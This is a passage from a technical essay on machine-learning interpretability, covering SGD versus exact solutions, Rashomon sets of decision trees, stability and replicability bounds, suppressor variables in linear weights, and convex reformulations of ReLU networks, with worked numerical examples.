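Stopping gradient descent early also makes the weights less sensitive to small changes in the targets. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.2 and no penalty, 100 full gradient steps lead to (0.498, 0.500) for the original targets and (0.502, 0.506) for the changed ones. The loss is almost flat in the direction that trades one weight for the other, and halving the remaining distance along it takes about 139,000 steps. In this example, adding a penalty or stopping far short of the optimum gives steadier weights than solving the unpenalised problem exactly.

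### Optimisation error and estimation error

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides a model's excess error on new data into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen kind may have a higher expected loss than the best possible predictor. Estimation error arises because training minimises the loss on a sample, not on the whole population. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm may stop before it reaches the minimum of the sample loss.

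An exact solver removes only the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet pointed out that when computing time is the limit, a rough method such as SGD can end with a lower total error than a more precise one, because it processes more examples in the same time. Making the optimisation error much smaller than the estimation error brings little benefit.

In the one-weight example from the first section, the exact weight was 0.6. Its standard error by the usual formula is √(0.2/1)/√5 = 0.2, though this is only a rough guide with two data points. SGD with a constant step settled at 0.524 or 0.619, depending on the order of the points. These two values differ by 0.095, less than half the standard error, so someone who wanted to know the true slope would gain little from the exact solution.

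More data can reverse this. If 200 examples showed the same pattern, the standard error would be about 0.014. SGD that alternated between the two kinds of point with the same step size would still settle at 0.524 or 0.619. The gap between these values would be nearly seven times the standard error, so it would be worth solving exactly or shrinking the steps.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared how much data resampling and random seeds affect neural networks' measured performance in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Across image, text and protein tasks, resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. Removing all seed-related variance would therefore leave much of the total. But resampling also changed the test examples, so part of its effect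 came from which examples the networks were tested on. These figures are also for variance in performance, not in explanations of the networks.

A direct comparison would train networks with several seeds on each of several samples, then split the variance of some quantity, such as a feature's importance:

total variance = variance between samples of the average over seeds + average variance between seeds within a sample

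The last term is zero for ridge regression. Its variance between samples could be larger or smaller than a neural network's, depending on the penalty and how strongly the features are correlated.

### Millions of nearly optimal trees

Sampling variation is easiest to see in decision trees, which many people consider the most readable kind of model. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. For small trees, a computer can search every possibility and prove that none scores better than the one it has found. The usual score to minimise is

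share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants and wants the most accurate decision tree with one question. Asking about income misclassifies 10 applicants, and asking about years in the current job misclassifies 11. The income tree is provably optimal, but that doesn't show that income determines who repays. Changing the label of one applicant whom the income tree gets right and the job tree gets wrong would make the job tree optimal. If the trees disagree about 15 applicants, the income tree is right about eight of them and the job tree about seven. Even if the income tree is right in eight out of 15 such cases in the wider population, the job tree would make fewer errors in about 40% of new samples with 15 disagreements.

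The proof that the income tree is optimal is correct, but it shows only that no other tree scores better on these 100 records. To call income the explanation, the reader must also assume that the one-applicant difference is meaningful. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) argues that, for Rashomon sets in general, treating the optimal model as the truth means treating a negligible difference in loss as meaningful, which is hard to justify.

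Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list every near-optimal tree for real datasets. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by adding its error rate to a penalty for its leaves, so lower scores are better. It finds the best possible score and multiplies it by 1 + ε to set a limit. If the best score is 0.34 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.374, so a tree with as many leaves as the best one may misclassify up to 3.4 more examples in every hundred. The program builds trees piece by piece, and it drops an unfinished tree, and every tree that could grow from it, as soon as the errors in its finished leaves plus its leaf penalty exceed the limit.

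The number of trees within the limit varied enormously. These approximate counts use λ = 0.01 and a 10% margin, except for the voting data, where the margin was 15%:

| Dataset | Examples | Yes/no features | Trees within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million |
| Monk2, a puzzle about robots | 169 | 11 | 106 million |
| COMPAS, rearrest within two years | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 |
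| FICO, loan default | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 1 |

The counts also depend on the settings. With λ = 0.005 and a 15% margin, COMPAS had about a trillion near-optimal trees.

Near-optimal trees can differ in their structure and in the features they rely on. On Monk2, Xin and colleagues found that these trees often differed in their top question, which usually carries the most information, and that even the ten best trees had diverse structures. On COMPAS, features that record prior offences were very important to some near-optimal trees and much less important to others.

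However, the number of trees overstates their variety. A tree that splits on income and then, on both branches, on job history can make the same predictions as one that splits on job history first and then on income. Edelhertz and colleagues note that a Rashomon set may contain many trees that differ in form but give identical predictions on the test data.

Small changes in the data can change which tree is best. When Xin and colleagues removed a chosen 1% of the examples from the restaurant data, the optimal tree could change, although trees that had scored well usually still scored well. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measured how far the new tree was from the old one after replacing 20% to 100% of the training data. The distance did not rise steadily with the share replaced, which the paper attributes to the instability of decision trees.

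### What a full list adds

A defender of exact methods can reply that we know about these alternatives only because someone solved the problem exactly. TreeFARMS needs the best possible score to identify which trees score close to it. Retraining on random subsets of the data is a poor substitute. In the 46 seconds that TreeFARMS took to find all 106 million trees for Monk2, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different trees. Other methods found about 20,000, and most of the trees from all these methods scored too far below the best to count.

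A complete list of good trees also shows what they have in common. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's lowest and highest importance across all the trees in the set, a range called model class reliance. If the lowest value is high, every good tree relies on the feature, and if the highest value is low, none relies on it much. When they predicted which drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that record how often a person goes to bars were the most important in all the well-performing trees. That conclusion is much safer than one drawn from the best tree alone. For the voting data, the list shows that no other tree within the chosen limits performs nearly as well as the best one.

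The list can also cover small changes in the data. Deleting k of n examples changes any tree's error rate by at most k/n. The tree that is best after the deletion therefore had an original score within 2k/n of the original best. It follows that the original list contains the new best tree whenever

ε ≥ 2k/(n × best score)

If the best score is 0.34, ε must be at least 0.02/0.34, or about 0.059, to guarantee that the set of near-optimal models includes the new best model after any 1% of the examples are deleted. A 10% margin is therefore enough. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the set remains valid under small shifts in the data. The drawback they found is that publishing many near-optimal models reveals more about the training data than publishing one.

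A reader can't inspect a trillion trees, so it matters how many are needed to identify the important features. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) produced the trees in order, best first, and measured a feature's importance by how much the scores worsened when they left it out. They resampled each of 29 datasets 20 times and compared the results from the single best tree and the best 100 trees with those from the best 10,000. For the top five features, they measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. It was at least 0.8 on 19 datasets with the best tree and on 26 with the best 100. The full ranking of features was less dependable, as its rank correlation with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees reached 0.7 on only five datasets with the best tree and on 17 with the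 best 100. The best tree therefore often identifies the features that matter most, but it is a poor guide to the exact order of the features.

Listing all the near-optimal trees has quickly become feasible for larger datasets. It used to require tight limits on tree depth and the number of features, as *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that was run on up to 11 million examples and 472 yes/no features. On a dataset of customers who cancel a service, it took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for Arslan and colleagues' exact method. Where the full list was available for comparison, it found at least 98% of the trees on average. It is faster because it estimates how good an unfinished tree can become, so it may miss some trees and cannot generally prove that a list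 is complete. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) draws conclusions about the set of near-optimal trees without listing them.

Near-ties between models can also help a reader. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest accepting a slightly suboptimal model if it is more useful, and report that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model. A doctor could choose a tree that uses only measurements available at the bedside. That tree would be easier to use, but the choice would depend on the doctor's needs as well as the data, which would also support other trees.

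### How far can one example move the solution?

Stability theory bounds how much a trained model depends on individual examples. The strict version, due to Bousquet and Elisseeff, requires that replacing any one training example changes the loss at any point by at most a small amount β, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Poggio, Voinea and Rosasco (2018) note in *Online Learning, Stability, and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that minimising a strongly convex loss always meets this condition. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which a ridge penalty ensures.

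For ridge regression, a similar limit follows from the formula for deleting an example. The weights change by A⁻¹xᵢr, where r is the new model's error on the deleted example and A = XᵀX + λI. Since A stretches every direction by at least λ, its inverse multiplies lengths by at most 1/λ:

change in the weights ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ × |r|/λ

The limit holds even if the features are nearly identical. The limit shrinks like 1/n if the inputs and labels are bounded and λ grows in proportion to the number of examples n. As Hsu and colleagues note, Bousquet and Elisseeff also found that stronger regularisation improves stability.

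The limit covers the worst case, so it can be very loose. In the example with nearly matching features, deleting the data point with target 1.02 when λ = 0.01 gives r = 0.02 and a limit of 2.84, but the weights move by only 0.01. With no penalty there is no limit, which is consistent with the jump from (1, 0) to (−1, 2).

SGD has a limit of its own, which Hardt, Recht and Singer derived in *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (2016). Imagine two runs that start from the same weights and make the same random draws, on datasets that differ in one of their n examples. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example cannot push the runs apart. A step on the differing example can separate them by at most 2ηL, where η is the step size and L is the largest possible gradient. Each step draws that example with probability 1/n, so after T steps the average gap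 is at most

2ηLT/n

This limit grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee is stronger for shorter training, as in the 100-step run above. The argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex. A step on a shared example can then increase the difference between two runs, as in Summers and Dinneen's one-bit test.

Poggio and colleagues study a learner that receives a stream of new examples. They require each update to lower the loss on the example just seen, on average, by an amount that shrinks to zero. They prove that SGD meets this condition if the loss is convex, the steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the average loss always slopes down towards a single best setting. The weights then converge to the best setting for the population, not just for one sample.

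Many stability results concern the loss or the predictions, which can be stable even when the weights are not. For example, the prediction at (1, 1) did not change when the weights went from (1, 0) to (−1, 2). Someone who wants to interpret the weights therefore needs a guarantee about the weights themselves, such as the ridge limit above.

Subbagging can also reduce sampling variation. It trains models on many random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. High-leverage examples are missing from some of the subsets, so they have less influence on the average. Edelhertz and colleagues tested subbagging on models that infer a cause of death from interviews with relatives. It made unstable classifiers more stable, but it could make stable ones less stable, because using a limited number of random subsets adds variation between runs.

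### Can a learner return the same model from a new sample?

Replicability is a stricter standard, which requires two independent samples to lead to exactly the same model. *Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) distinguishes it from reproducibility, which uses the same data again, and compares reproducibility to pseudodeterminism. Van Name's pseudodeterministic training therefore provides reproducibility but does not guarantee replicability.

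Exact solutions rarely meet this standard on their own. Two large samples might give weights of 0.601 and 0.599. Rounding to the nearest tenth makes both 0.6, but if the true weight in the population is 0.65, about half of all samples will round to 0.6 and half to 0.7. Moving the rounding points only changes which true weights cause this problem. As the true weight goes from 0.6 to 0.7, the most common answer has to change somewhere, and at that point no answer comes up more than half the time.

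Two analysts can avoid this by agreeing, before they look at their data, to shift all the rounding points by the same random amount. If their estimates differ by 0.002 and the rounding points are 0.1 apart, a rounding point falls between the estimates with probability 0.002/0.1, or 2%. The analysts get the same answer the other 98% of the time, whatever the true weight is. If each analyst chose a separate shift, their answers would almost never match.

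The formal results follow the same pattern. Impagliazzo and colleagues defined a learner as replicable if it usually returns the same model from two samples when it uses the same internal randomness on both. They proved that the chance of agreement can be raised arbitrarily close to 1. Chase and colleagues studied global stability, which drops the shared randomness. They proved that if a learner must handle every possible labelling of d inputs accurately, no single model can be guaranteed to appear with a probability above 1/d, which is 1% for 100 inputs.

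A deterministic learner has no internal randomness to share, so it faces the same limit. Chase and colleagues conclude that, except in trivial cases, a replicable learner must be randomised. This challenges the view that removing randomness makes results more dependable, but the theorem concerns the worst possible population. In an easier case, where the true weight is 0.62, ordinary rounding gives 0.6 from nearly every large sample.

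Chase and colleagues also propose a weaker goal, called list replicability, in which the learner almost always returns one model from a short list that does not depend on the sample. In the rounding example, the list could be 0.6 and 0.7. They prove that the best achievable global stability is exactly 1 divided by the length of the shortest such list. A scientist could publish the list, and others could check it with new data.

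These results assume that some model of the chosen kind makes no errors. Earlier work had shown that without this assumption, a learner can have a fixed chance of repeating the same model only if it chooses from a finite set of models. *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (Blondal, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this remains true even if the best model's error is tiny, as long as it may be above zero. If the chance of repetition may fall as the required accuracy rises, the learner can also choose from any infinite set that is learnable online. This excludes rules of the form "answer yes if x is above t", where x and t can be any real numbers.

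Sharing an SGD seed does not provide this kind of replicability, because training a neural network can magnify small differences between samples. The shared shift in the rounding example works because rounding removes those differences.

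## Can people read the weights of an exactly solved classifier?

Even if every new sample led to the same weights, readers could be wrong to take a large weight as a sign that its input is closely related to the target. The best possible linear model can put as much weight on an input unrelated to the target as on the input that holds all the information about it.

### A large weight on an unrelated input

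Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A physiological marker reveals a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's baseline differs between them. In a simple version with four patients, disease counts as +1 and health as −1. The baseline is +1 for one sex and −1 for the other, and the marker reading is the sum of the disease value and the baseline.

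| Patient | Disease (target) | Sex | Marker reading | Score from the marker alone | Score from both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Least squares on the marker alone gives it a weight of 0.5. That model can't separate patients B and C, who have the same reading. Least squares on sex alone gives a weight of zero, because half the patients of each sex have the disease. With both inputs, the weights must satisfy

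8w₁ + 4w₂ = 4

4w₁ + 4w₂ = 0

The only zero-loss solution gives the marker a weight of 1 and sex a weight of −1, so the two weights are now equal in size. More patients of the same four kinds would not change these weights, and SGD would reach them too if it ran to the minimum.

Statisticians call an input like sex in this example a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Here, the model subtracts the baseline from the reading.

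The weight of −1 correctly describes how the score changes when sex changes and the marker reading stays the same. A reading of 0 means disease for one sex and health for the other. The weight is misleading only if someone reads it as showing whether one sex gets the disease more often. Wilming and colleagues warn that a clinician who saw the weight could wrongly conclude that sex is correlated with the disease or even helps to cause it.

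A suppressor can also get more weight than the informative input. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with a closed-form solution. One input averaged 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second input had the same average in both. The optimal solution gave the second, uninformative input twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score had a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the informative input alone and 0.04 for the other. No classifier could make fewer errors on data from these distributions, so neither better training nor a larger sample would help.

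Even the sign of a weight can depend on which other inputs the model has. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Suppose 80 of 100 older people are vaccinated, but only 20 of 100 younger people are, and flu strikes as follows:

| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
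|---|---|---|
| Older people | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Younger people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

Overall, 25% of vaccinated people and 20% of unvaccinated people catch flu. Least squares with an intercept gives vaccination a weight of +0.05 when it is the only input. Adding age group changes the weight to −0.10. Both solutions are exact and unique, yet a reader who saw only the first model might decide against the vaccine.

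### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues wrote for brain researchers, who often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. The weights show how to combine the inputs to get the score, but a researcher who wants such a map needs to know how strongly the score's signal is present in each input. Haufe and colleagues call these strengths an activation pattern.

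To find it, they predict each input from the score instead of the score from the inputs. If all averages are zero, least squares gives the pattern

a = Σw/(wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how each input varies and how each pair varies together, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the score. So the repair has a closed form too. For the four patients, the marker has a variance of 2, sex has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The score also has a variance of 1, so the pattern is

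- marker: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- sex: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The formula needs only the weights and the data, so it works for any linear classifier, however someone trained it.

For ordinary least squares, the equations that determine w make the repaired weights, Σw, equal to the covariance of each input with the target, which anyone can calculate without fitting a model. Haufe and colleagues conclude that least squares improves prediction but adds nothing to interpretation beyond what studying the inputs one at a time would provide.

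This equality no longer holds exactly when training includes a penalty. For the four patients, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives the marker a weight of 0.69 and sex a weight of −0.55. The model then subtracts too little of the baseline, so the repaired pattern gives sex a sixth of the marker's value instead of zero.

Haufe and colleagues also tested the repair on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors arranged in a square. A signal reached two corners of the square, and a stronger distractor reached one of those corners and a third corner. When they trained logistic regression, the correlation between the weights and the true map of the signal was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. After the repair, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99, and the plain covariance of each sensor with the class matched the true map equally well.

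All three sets of weights were large in the corner that only the distractor reached. These misleading weights were so consistent across the 100 datasets that a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. So a reader can't identify suppressors by retraining the model and discarding the weights that change. A sparse model may also keep suppressors, because predicting well may require them.

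The repair also gave more plausible results on real brain wave recordings. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a resting person's recording and measured how well a single electrical source in the brain could explain each map. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the repaired patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the raw weights.

Brain researchers still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to support vector machines and says their weights have no direct neurophysiological interpretation. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age from brain connectivity, and warns that interpreting the raw weights biologically can be "severely misleading".

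People need the pattern to learn about the disease, but it doesn't describe how the model works. They need the weights to predict the model's behaviour. For example, a hospital that saw the pattern's value of zero for sex might stop recording patients' sex and enter 0 for everyone. The model's scores for the four patients would then be 2, 0, 0 and −2, and it could no longer diagnose B or C.

### Do explanation methods handle suppressors better?

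Wilming and colleagues tested whether popular explanation methods would ignore suppressors. They generated 100 datasets of 8 × 8 images, knowing which pixels were related to the class, and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each explanation method by the chance that it would rank a random related pixel above a random unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5.

When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, activation patterns and a few similar methods scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values between examples and measures how much the predictions worsen. Some methods gave more importance to a corner that held only the distractor than to a corner that held only the signal.

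Wilming and colleagues also happened to compare training methods, because they fitted the same kind of classifier once with scikit-learn's logistic regression and once as a single-layer neural network trained with Adam, a relative of SGD. The weights differed slightly, but both sets misleadingly highlighted suppressors. Both programs were solving a convex problem, though neither used a closed-form solution.

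Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what each method does. Their data have an informative input with noise of standard deviation s₁ and a suppressor with standard deviation s₂, and c is the correlation between the suppressor and that noise. For each unit of weight on the informative input, the optimal classifier puts a weight of

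−c·s₁/s₂

on the suppressor. The problem is therefore small if the correlation is weak, and large if the suppressor's values vary little compared with the noise it removes. In the linear discriminant example, c is about −0.77 and s₁/s₂ is about 2.6, which gives the weight of 2.

The usual SHAP values for this classifier are the weights multiplied by the inputs, so the suppressor's SHAP value is nonzero whenever c is nonzero. For patient A, whose score is 1, SHAP would attribute +2 to the marker and −1 to sex. LIME and permutation importance also involve the suppressor, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision.

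Activation patterns and FIRM both give it exactly zero. FIRM measures how much the average score changes with one input when the other inputs vary with it as they do in the data. Among the four patients, the average score is zero for each sex, so FIRM would give sex no importance.

Whether these results count against SHAP depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically related to the target. SHAP breaks that rule, but its −1 for patient A accurately describes the model's calculation. The rule can also exclude inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. Neither switch alone is related to the alarm, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it completely. The 2023 paper covers only a linear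 problem and calls for clearer definitions for cases with interactions like this one.

Suppressors are probably common outside simulations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanation methods, reports that background pixels become suppressors when smoothing correlates their noise with the object's, and that explanation methods tend to highlight these pixels.

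### Convex training with an unreadable result

With suppressors, a reader can at least see one weight per input. Other models with convex training problems don't offer even that. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. In its simplest form, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·scoreᵢ)

where C is a positive number that the user picks and the sum runs over the training examples. This is a convex problem. Yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in a table that rates families of models, deny SVMs all three kinds of transparency (simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency) and recommend separate explanation methods for them.

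That rating seems too harsh. Their argument about a linear model's understandable error surface should also apply to an SVM's convex surface. An SVM with three inputs and a straight boundary is just a weighted sum, as easy to calculate by hand as a linear regression. Their verdict on the other two kinds of transparency is much more convincing for SVMs with kernels, which can draw curved boundaries.

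A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression uses one, and it has a closed-form solution:

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

score(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

Here K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples. The model has one parameter for each training example instead of one for each input feature.

These parameters reveal little, as the two-point example from the first section shows. Its training data are y = +1 at x = 1 and y = −1 at x = −2. With λ = 1 and the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the parameters are 0.503 and −0.503. At x = 7, this model's score is about 0.000000008, because 7 is far from both training points. Ordinary ridge regression with λ = 1 has a weight of 0.5, so its score there is 3.5. Both models are exact solutions for the same data, but only the ridge weight directly shows how the score changes as x grows.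 In the kernel model, that depends on the shape of the kernel.

With 10,000 training examples, the model would have 10,000 such parameters, and each prediction would require computing 10,000 similarities. As with ordinary ridge regression, a reader could still calculate exactly how much each training label contributed to a prediction.

Researchers have had to add something to the training problem to make kernel models readable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How to improve the interpretability of kernel learning*, start from regularised least squares with a kernel and write that a model's interpretability "is not innate". Experts first supply a function that expresses what they know about the subject. Training then balances accuracy against the model's distance from that function, measured by the variance of the difference between the two, so a model that is always 5 higher than the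 experts' function counts as a perfect match. The researchers tested this method on a version of the SVM with squared loss.

Linear models without kernels also become unreadable if they have enough inputs. At five seconds per input, a person would need about 14 hours to calculate one prediction from 10,000 inputs. A neural network with two inputs and three hidden units needs nine multiplications per prediction, which illustrates Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than a large linear model. Lipton also grants that linear models seem to have a better track record in studies of the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

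### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether visible weights help people. It reports four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. The model had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same flats, and the two models' rounded predictions matched for nearly every flat.

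The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got these weights by rounding the exact least-squares weights to make the model easier to read, moving each by at most a quarter of its standard error. In the eight-feature model, they kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area and fitted the other six around them. The most readable version of the model therefore fit the training data slightly worse than the exact least-squares weights would have.

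The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting the model's output for a new flat. This directly tests simulatability and supports the common view that small, visible linear models are easier to simulate. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though most would have made better estimates by copying the model's predictions.

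Seeing the weights made people worse at noticing a serious error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who saw the weights corrected this overpricing less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with 750 people, using prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

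The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In a fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message pointing this out. Visible weights again made people less likely to correct the price if they had not seen the message, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

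Reading the weights can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange flats by looking at the large weight on bathrooms and working out where it would cause errors. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for faults, while the participants were members of the public pricing one flat after another.

In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. One of those weights was negative, so more rooms lowered the predicted price, to account for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have confused people or looked like a mistake. As in the disease example, the weight makes sense only together with the other inputs.

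Other studies partly support this. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model with six readable contributions and a black-box part that supplied 10% of the prediction. But *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects how well people pick the more accurate of two models. A short list of weights may help someone predict a model's output without helping them judge whether that output is right.

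None of these experiments compared an exact solution with the same kind of model trained by SGD. The closest is *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), which changed the training objective to make explanations of the model more reliable. Participants needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task with the resulting model, compared with 11.45 with a normally trained one. This shows that changing the objective can make a model's explanations more useful to people, but the experiment did not vary how exactly the objective was solved.

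Linear regression on a few features would be a poor choice for the missing comparison, because if SGD ran long enough with shrinking steps, both groups of participants would see practically the same weights. The experiment would need a model for which exact training and SGD produce visibly different results.

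## Can neural networks be solved exactly, and are they clearer when they are?

Neural networks are obvious candidates for comparing exactly solved models with those trained by SGD, because different runs of SGD produce visibly different networks. The comparison also requires an exactly solved network. Researchers have found several ways to build one, but so far each works only on small problems, depends on random draws, or solves only part of the network.

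### Many global minima

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, so a network with 20 hidden units can reach the same lowest loss at up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ settings of the weights.

A large network also has global minima that compute different functions. Take a network that fits the two training points from the first section, +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −2, and add one more hidden unit:

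c·max(0, x − 1)

This unit outputs zero at both training points, so c doesn't affect the loss. But the unit adds 6c to the score at x = 7, so we can choose c to produce any score there while the network stays at a global minimum. This means we can't infer the network's behaviour at x = 7 just from knowing that training reached a global minimum.

### Does SGD reach a global minimum at all?

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can be solved exactly, partly because they consider different losses. If the loss is the squared error with no penalty, a loss of zero must be a global minimum, so anyone can check a solution that reaches it. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) cites several proofs that gradient descent from a random start fits every training example if the network is wide enough.

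Width helps because a wider network is more likely to start with weights from which training can fit both points. In a network without offsets, whose score is a sum of terms α·max(0, ux), a unit with positive u responds only to the training point at 1, and a unit with negative u only to the one at −2. If all the weights start positive, no unit responds to −2, so gradient descent with small steps fits the point at 1 and stops with a loss of 1. If at least one unit starts with both its weights positive and another with both negative, training fits both points. When each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the probability of such a start is 12.5% with two units and 99.4% with 20.

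Pilanci and Ergen object that the proofs describe networks so wide that their hidden units hardly change from their random starting values. Such networks learn almost no features, and experiments suggest that their behavior doesn't fully explain why ordinary networks work so well.

With weight decay, the lowest possible loss is above zero and nobody knows it in advance, so a researcher can't tell from the loss alone whether SGD has reached it. Pilanci and Ergen report cases where training with backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients for SGD, ended with a loss above the global minimum. They could tell because they had found another way to calculate that minimum.

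### Turning a network into a convex problem

Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The score is

α₁·max(0, u₁ᵀx) + … + αₘ·max(0, uₘᵀx)

and training minimises half the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty, ½β times the sum of all the squared weights. This problem isn't convex, but Pilanci and Ergen turn it into one that is:

1. *List the activation patterns.* For any weights u, a hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the rest. The list of which examples turn it on is its activation pattern. There are only finitely many patterns, however many values u can take.
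2. *Treat each pattern separately.* As long as a unit keeps the same pattern, its outputs on the training examples are linear in u. They are DXu, where D is a matrix that keeps the rows of X for the examples that are on and sets the others to zero.
3. *Merge the two sets of weights.* Doubling u and halving α changes nothing, so only their product matters. The penalty is smallest when u and α have equal size, and it then equals β times the length of the product. Call the product v if α is positive, and −w if α is negative.
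4. *Add a constraint.* Each v and w must actually produce the pattern it belongs to.

The result is to minimise

½‖Σ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

where the sums run over all the patterns. This is a convex problem, and its lowest value equals that of the original network, provided the network has enough hidden units. The number needed is never more than one above the number of training examples.

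For the two training points there are two useful patterns: on at 1 and off at −2, or the reverse. With β = 0.1, the solution has v = 0.9 for the former and w = −0.475 for the latter. All the other weights are zero, so the network is

score(x) = 0.9·max(0, x) − 0.475·max(0, −x)

It consists of two linear rules, with a slope of 0.9 for positive inputs and 0.475 for negative ones. Pilanci and Ergen describe ReLU networks in general as sparse mixtures of linear models, because the penalty sets most of the vᵢ and wᵢ to zero. This makes a small network easier to understand, because each remaining unit has a list of the training examples it applies to and a linear rule for them.

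The convex problem is also useful to people who train with SGD. Its dual, a companion problem, gives a lower limit on the loss, so they can calculate how far above the global minimum a trained network's loss might be.

### Units built from training examples

Pilanci (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, goes further and gives a formula for the hidden units. If there is a single input feature, at least one optimal network has the form

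score(x) = t + Σ zⱼ·max(0, x − xⱼ) + Σ z′ⱼ·max(0, xⱼ − x)

where the xⱼ are the training inputs. Each unit measures how far x lies to one side of a training example, so the slope of the score can change only at training examples. Finding the numbers zⱼ, z′ⱼ and t is a lasso problem, which is convex.

Convexity doesn't make the answer unique, however. If the penalty is tiny and leaves the offsets out, as in Pilanci's version, all three of these networks are optimal for the two training points:

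| Network | Score at −2 | Score at 1 | Score at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
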